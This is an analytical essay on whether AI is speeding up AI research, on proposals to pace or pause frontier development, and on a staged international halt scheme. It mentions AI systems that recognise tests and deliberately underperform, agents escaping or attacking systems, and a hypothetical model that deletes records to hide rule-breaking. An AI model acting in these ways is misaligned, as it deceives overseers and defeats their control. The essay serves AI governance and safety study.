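### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's safety rules treat a large speed-up in AI progress as a warning sign. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses a threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

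A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure the speed-up. They studied computing power, staffing, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

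Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. It also provides little information about messier work, where answers are hard to mark. Readers cannot check the stronger evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what the team had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

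The range is too wide for anyone to say for certain whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part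 in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. A more useful rule would require the company to act at a set level of confidence, for example once there is a 30% chance that the speed-up exceeds two. Anthropic could then have met the threshold in August without first settling whether its best estimate was slightly too high.

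Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from using more computing power and from finding better methods. If the two had contributed equally and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

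Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, in which case multiplying labor by four only doubles the rate of discovery. Labor therefore has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

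The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends heavily on the assumed weights of labor and experiments. If labor counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the same speed-up would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labor. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. But even the low end would be a big change in how fast a company can work.

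By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as a main finding that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google also found that people remained involved.

Both findings could be right, since Anthropic may have automated more of its research. AI could also be contributing even if overall progress is no faster, because the remaining problems may have become harder. The evidence also differs in quality, since Google assessed itself, while METR was an outside assessor but could publish only what Anthropic allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. The steadier acceleration appears only when the unreleased models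 are included. People outside the companies therefore have to judge this warning sign without the most important data, and testing public models is becoming a poorer substitute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Who wants to slow down, and how

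In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but does not ask for a pause itself. It argues that these tools are needed because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI added that this works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

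Amodei wants a slowdown but not a stop. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. An evacuation works if people stay away until the volcano calms down, but a halt in training makes a dangerous model safer only if somebody uses the time to work on its safety.

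In November he proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version with each model that advances the frontier. Such a rule doesn't depend on a warning sign, because it applies to every important new model whether or not it looks dangerous. But somebody has to decide which models count, and a company in a hurry could describe a large advance as several small ones.

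The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but considers even 90 days too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China proved determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

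Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he puts more weight on what an authoritarian state might do if it built such AI first. He also wants talks with China, but his plan would start without them. Neither has strong evidence about how long the safety work will take. An American pause could lead China to negotiate, as Lifland hopes, or to speed up its own AI development.

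OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same general direction. Lotz reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The Decoder describes an earlier OpenAI proposal for an international body that could slow development. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against his view, though the delay was short.

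President Trump has refused to slow AI development, and his administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The administration has since accepted some precautions. Amodei credits it with an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators and with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear to obtain rules that would suit it and burden smaller companies. Established companies in many industries have done this, and Anthropic could afford expensive testing requirements more easily than a startup could. The signatures from rival companies do not refute him, because all the leading companies could benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. But a proposal that serves a company's interests can still be right, so the charge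 is a stronger argument against letting companies measure the warning signs themselves than against the proposal itself. A company has a reason to report a result just below the threshold if crossing it brings restrictions, or just above it if the restrictions fall mainly on competitors.

### No authority and no false-alarm rate

No international body can order a halt to AI training, or even declare an AI emergency as WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency. The planned hotline between the United States and China would serve part of the purpose of the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report outbreaks. But it would connect only two governments, and nobody at either end would be responsible for deciding for the rest of the world whether an incident was serious.

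Whoever had that job would also not know how often the warning signs turn out to be false alarms. Calculating that rate for precursory capabilities would require a list of models that had the lesser ability and a record of how many later acquired the dangerous one. For research speed-up, there is only one detailed outside assessment, and it covers one company. There have been more incidents, but no catastrophe to compare them with.

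A long run of harmless incidents would be only limited evidence of safety. Suppose agents had escaped 100 times without causing a catastrophe. If each escape had a 3% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 would be harmless, so the record could not firmly rule out a risk of nearly 3% per escape. That is over four times the probability that justified evacuating the imaginary town. The calculation also assumes that the next escape will be like the earlier ones, but the next agents to escape will probably be more capable.

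## Drafting a staged halt on AI training

Governments writing rules for halting AI training could borrow from volcano alert scales and the International Health Regulations. They would have to adapt most of what they borrowed, because AI differs from volcanoes and viruses in ways that affect when a halt is worthwhile and who can order one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An official at a Japanese volcano can look up how 59 earlier warnings turned out. No such record exists for AI, so any probability has to come from expert judgment or forecasting models, and nobody can check either against past catastrophes.

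Unlike a volcano, an AI company knows which test result would stop its training, and it usually designs and runs the test. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call a related problem "detection asymmetry": developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and they have the least reason to report it. Governments can also hide an outbreak. AI testing has a further problem that outbreak monitoring doesn't, because a model able to deceive its developers might recognize a test and deliberately underperform on it.

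Halting AI training also benefits whoever keeps training. If one company halts, its competitors can take its customers, and a rival state may catch up. A town that evacuates gives the next town no such advantage. A country that reports an outbreak suffers if others close their borders, but reporting doesn't put it behind in a race with its neighbors.

Finally, an evacuation takes people out of danger, while a halt only allows time to make AI safer or agree on better rules. When the halt ends, developers can resume training where they stopped.

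### How much risk a halt removes

The basic cost-loss rule, which is to act when p is greater than C/L, assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If a halt removes only a share r of the risk, it is worth its cost when

p × r > C/L

Suppose a four-month halt by all the leading developers would cost $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. C/L is then 0.1%. If the halt removed the whole risk, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would justify it. If it removed only 5% of the risk (r = 5%), the chance would have to be above 2%. The dollar figures are illustrative, and anyone who includes human extinction in the loss would use a much larger figure for L.

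The value of r depends partly on how long dangerous AI is delayed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled Amodei's proposal to wait before using each new model in research on better models. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait applies to each new model. It isn't much longer because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

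Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, whose own estimates are similar but not independent, since they come from the same model. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He calls the assumptions generous, because the wait would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. He also stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

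Changing one assumption in the model can shift its forecast far more than the 60-day wait does. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the same model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a research result has real value outside the laboratory. This moved the projected arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is about five times the delay from the 60-day wait.

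Calculating r from the length of a delay also requires an assumption about how much safer AI becomes with each month gained. In the table, a year of delay is assumed to remove 15% of the risk, with each day contributing equally, and C/L is 0.1% throughout.

| Measure | Modeled delay | r | Chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late while research continues | 2–3 days | 0.1% | Near certainty |
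| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a company's computing power | About a year | 15% | 0.7% |

The first estimate is Lifland's and the last is from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The delays apply to somewhat different milestones, so the comparison is rough. The measures would also cause different losses. If a 14-day wait causes 14/60 of the losses of a 60-day one, it is worthwhile at a probability of about 1.5%, so the shorter wait has at least as much benefit relative to its losses.

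Unlike a repeated wait, a single halt can delay dangerous AI by about its own length, or by less if companies keep collecting chips and ideas and catch up quickly afterward. Governments would therefore need to halt training and the research behind it for about four months to gain the 126 days that give an r of about 5%.

The 15% is the least certain number. If a year of delay removed half the risk, r would be 17% for the 126 days, and a 0.6% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify the halt. If a year removed only 5% of the risk, the chance would have to be 5.8%. People who expect safety research to succeed quickly therefore have the best reason to support a short halt. Amodei is closer to that view than Lifland is.

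Rivals can reduce r or make it negative. Suppose the companies that halt account for 70% of the risk, and halting cuts that risk by a tenth. If the rivals' 30% grows by a tenth because they hurry to take the lead, the halt removes 7% − 3%, or 4%, of the total risk. If it grows by a quarter, the total risk rises slightly, and the halt can't be justified however likely a catastrophe is. Leicht (2026) has a similar case in mind in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* when he calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position.

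Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible for companies that follow the leader closely, but the effect would shrink as they caught up.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below has four stages. It assumes a small international secretariat led by someone the participating governments appoint. A dagger (†) marks an entry that none of the cases supports.

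| Stage | Evidence | Action | Who decides | Duration and stand-down rule | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information sharing | A precursory capability, or a model that escapes, breaks into a system or hides its actions, even if it does no harm | The developer tells its government and the secretariat within 24 hours | Nobody; the duty is automatic | 30 days†; lapses unless new evidence appears | A yearly count of all reports, including those that came to nothing |
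| 2. Outside inspection | A second, independent sign | Inspectors enter without needing an invitation† and check the evidence; the developer prepares to stop | The head of the secretariat | 14 days; lapses unless the head extends it | Inspectors publish their findings and disagreements |
| 3. Short stop to one run | Inspectors cannot rule out a dangerous capability or a loss of control | The developer stops training the model and using it internally, except for safety tests | The national government | 14 days, renewable; ends sooner if outside testers confirm a repair | The government publishes its reasons when it acts and when it stops |
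| 4. General halt | Other developers' models have the same problem, and p × r is above the agreed C/L† | All participating developers stop training above a set capability and stop the research behind it; safety work continues† | The participating governments by vote† | 120 days†; lapses unless renewed, and ends in steps | An independent inquiry, however the halt ends |

Stage 1 copies the health regulations, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox within 24 hours. Stage 1 needs only weak evidence, so its response should take little effort, as at Long Valley, where the lowest status led only to internal notifications. The draft includes the yearly count because volcano observers often fail to record unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption, whereas people can judge Japan's warnings because its false alarms are on record.

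The inspection in stage 2 is meant to prevent a repeat of the mistake on Guadeloupe, where scientists reported fresh glass and did not receive a second laboratory's results until a month later. The requirement for an independent sign comes from the Ebola declaration of 2026, when two unconnected travelers gave WHO stronger evidence than two members of one family would have. The example of WHO's Director-General also shows that one person can act quickly. The 14 days match the yellow alert at Long Valley, but they suit only an inspection of a single incident, since METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate a research speed-up. METR was there by invitation, and WHO's investigators need the affected government's cooperation, so a right to enter would be new. The findings would be published because residents of L'Aquila could not read the experts' minutes before the earthquake.

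The wording "cannot rule out" in stage 3 has a precedent at Anthropic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's two pauses support the length of the stop, and the draft requires outside testers because OpenAI judged its own repairs. The draft leaves the order to a national government, as in Italy, where the civil protection department sets the alert level on expert advice. The review is modelled on WHO's published reasons for the 2026 declaration.

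The stop has to cover use of the model inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains that the most dangerous step may come before release, when a company lets a model take over its research. A short stop to one run is unlikely to gain much time, as the first row of the table of delays shows. The purpose of the stop is to contain a model while people examine it.

Stage 4 has the least support. None of the cases involved rivals jointly halting a technology because of a probability estimate, so they support only the plan for ending the halt. WHO's recommendations lapse unless someone renews them, governments eased COVID-19 measures one step at a time, and Califano ordered a review of the 1976 vaccination program after it ended.

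Officials may skip stages, as the Hawaiian observatory did at Mauna Loa. At any stage, they may also allow an exception that *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes for waiting periods. An auditor could permit the early release of one named version of a model for a specific emergency, such as an attack by another AI system, and a higher body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

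### What other proposals add

Gomez and colleagues wrote criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor asks whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders, and whether the incident was a near miss. An incident goes straight to the top category, even if nobody has been hurt, when AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are stolen, or the developer loses control of the model. This rule follows WHO's list of diseases that governments must always report.

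In a test on ten incidents, the criteria called for international coordination in five, an alert in two and no international response in three. The five included a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, and a wave of sexualized fake images that reached about 6,700 an hour. The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

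The test is useful but small, and the people who wrote the criteria also applied them. It provides little evidence about false alarms because it does not show how many harmless incidents the criteria would escalate. The severity scores are also inconsistent. Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images passed the severity test when counted together, but also that the images fell short of the required level in every category of harm.

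Their criticism of existing laws is stronger. California's law on advanced AI counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Under a similar rule, a volcano observatory would not have to report rising magma until an eruption had caused such harm. Their own criteria would probably have put the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents straight into the top category, as a loss of control.

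They also point out that some harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, have no clear beginning. For these they suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. The same method might suit the speed-up in AI research, which is gradual and would never produce an incident report under stage 1.

Mengesha is more concerned with what happens after somebody raises an alarm. He proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for what they would do if a particular event occurred. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. The registry would help the scheme above, because governments could find out before a crisis that two companies' plans conflict, or that nobody has planned for a general halt. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file plans they don't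 intend to carry out. A bond would deter them only if it were large compared with the profit from continuing.

Zhang and colleagues start from China's emergency system. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan put AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and recovering. Zhang and colleagues would require developers to write safety policies for the first two, stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do at each threshold. After an incident, developers would review its causes without punishing anyone.

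In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that includes something similar to stages 2 and 3. Models that approach a "yellow line" get extra safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development. Compliance is the weak point, in China and elsewhere. Of 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

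None of these proposals specifies when every developer should stop. The two governments that matter most could still use them to set up compatible early stages, with the same definition of a reportable incident and the same deadline for reporting it, long before they agree on a general halt.

### One alarm with two endings

Suppose a company finds that a model in training reached an outside server during a test. It reports this within 24 hours. On day 5 it discovers that records of the model's actions are missing, which looks like a second, independent sign. The head of the secretariat sends inspectors. By day 19 they still cannot rule out that the model deleted the records to hide what it had done, so the national government stops the run for 14 days.

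On day 26 another company finds that its own model's records have gaps. Seven experts separately estimate the chance that continued training will lead to a catastrophe. Their estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 8.5% and 12%, which average 4%. With p at 4% and r at 5%, p × r is 0.2%, twice the agreed C/L of 0.1%. Without the two highest estimates the average would be 1.5% and the halt would not be justified, so the governments question those two experts before voting. They find the experts' reasons convincing and begin a general halt on day 33.

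**A false alarm.** On day 60 inspectors discover that both companies used the same record-keeping software and that a fault in it had erased files at both. The second sign was therefore not independent. The model had reached the server through an ordinary configuration error. The governments end the halt on day 63, after 30 of its 120 days, at a cost of about $25 billion.

**A justified halt.** The software turns out to work properly. In a closed environment, researchers find that both models delete records that show them breaking rules. A third company then admits that it saw the same behavior months earlier and did not disclose it. Developers retrain the models and improve their monitoring, and outside testers spend weeks trying to defeat the new safeguards. Training resumes in steps from day 153.

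No catastrophe occurs in either ending, so the inquiry has to judge the halt by the evidence.

| Who | After the false alarm | After the justified halt |
|---|---|---|
| The company that reported first | Answers for the configuration error, but not for the cost of the halt | The same, and for repairing its model |
| The third company | Nothing to answer for | Answers for hiding a reportable sign |
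| The inspectors | Answer for not checking the shared software earlier | Answer for the accuracy of their findings |
| The experts | Answer for giving honest reasons, not for the outcome | The same |
| The governments | Answer for the threshold, the vote and any compensation | Answer for the threshold, the vote and the decision to resume |

Whether the false alarm was reasonable depends mainly on whether the inspectors did their job. They did if the fault was hard to find, but they were careless if a phone call to the software's maker would have revealed it in the first week, even though the experts and governments reasoned correctly from what the inspectors told them.

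### Objections

The objection that the warning signs are too weak to justify stopping is often correct for a general halt. If a precursory capability raises the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the chance is still below the 2% needed to justify a halt when r is 5%. Likewise, a destructive earthquake remains unlikely after most swarms of small ones. But a weak sign can justify a report or an inspection, which cost little, and an inspection may produce much better evidence. The objection also depends on people agreeing that the chance was low to begin with.

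**The stages are too slow if AI improves suddenly.** The imaginary governments took 33 days to reach a general halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If a takeover came in 6 months, the procedure would use up almost a fifth of that time.

Skipping stages would help, and so would automatic stops like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. Governments could also let the head of the secretariat order an immediate three-day general stop. That would give everyone time to look at the evidence and cost about $2.5 billion at the rate assumed above, but no case supports giving one person that power.

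None of this helps if a dangerous ability appears without warning, as some eruptions do. Only measures that are always in force can cover that case. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining two such measures. A limit on the computing power used for capabilities research slows progress immediately, and a rule that companies may use only older models in that research has more effect later. A government could adopt both and keep the staged scheme for emergencies.

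**States probably won't accept an outsider who can declare a halt, at least at first.** Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic while governments distrust one another and have reasons to hide what their AI can do. The United States left WHO even though its Director-General can only give advice. The scheme therefore lets its secretariat send inspectors and publish findings, but only governments can halt training. Some governments may not accept even inspections.

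Mengesha recommends starting within one country or between two, with compatible procedures so that others can join later. The United States and China could begin with stage 1 over their planned incident hotline. A partial scheme would have a smaller r, and its general halt might do harm if rivals sped up in response, so governments should leave out stage 4 until the scheme covers most of the leading developers.

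Leaving the decision to the companies would avoid the argument over sovereignty but create a worse problem, because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports that power but expects constant disputes over it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Those disputes would especially affect stages 3 and 4.

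**The world needs a halt now, without waiting for a warning sign.** Christiano wants a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe and secure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He writes that slowing to 50 would not be enough and that the driver needs to stop the car.

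The formula gives this objection considerable support. Someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is far above the 2% threshold and has no reason to wait for another sign. If governments agreed with that estimate and thought a four-month halt would remove 5% of the risk, they should start one now. Opponents of an immediate halt have to argue that the chance is much lower, that a halt would do much more harm, or that r is close to zero because the time would be wasted or rivals would continue. Amodei relies mostly on the harm a halt would do and on the danger from rivals. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and any delay would postpone those cures.

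An immediate halt would still need inspectors, a way to check that everyone had stopped and a rule for ending it. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A fixed date is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but safety researchers might finish their work years earlier or still be far from finished when it arrives. Ending the halt once developers met a safety condition would fit the danger better, but governments would need someone they all trusted to decide when that had happened.
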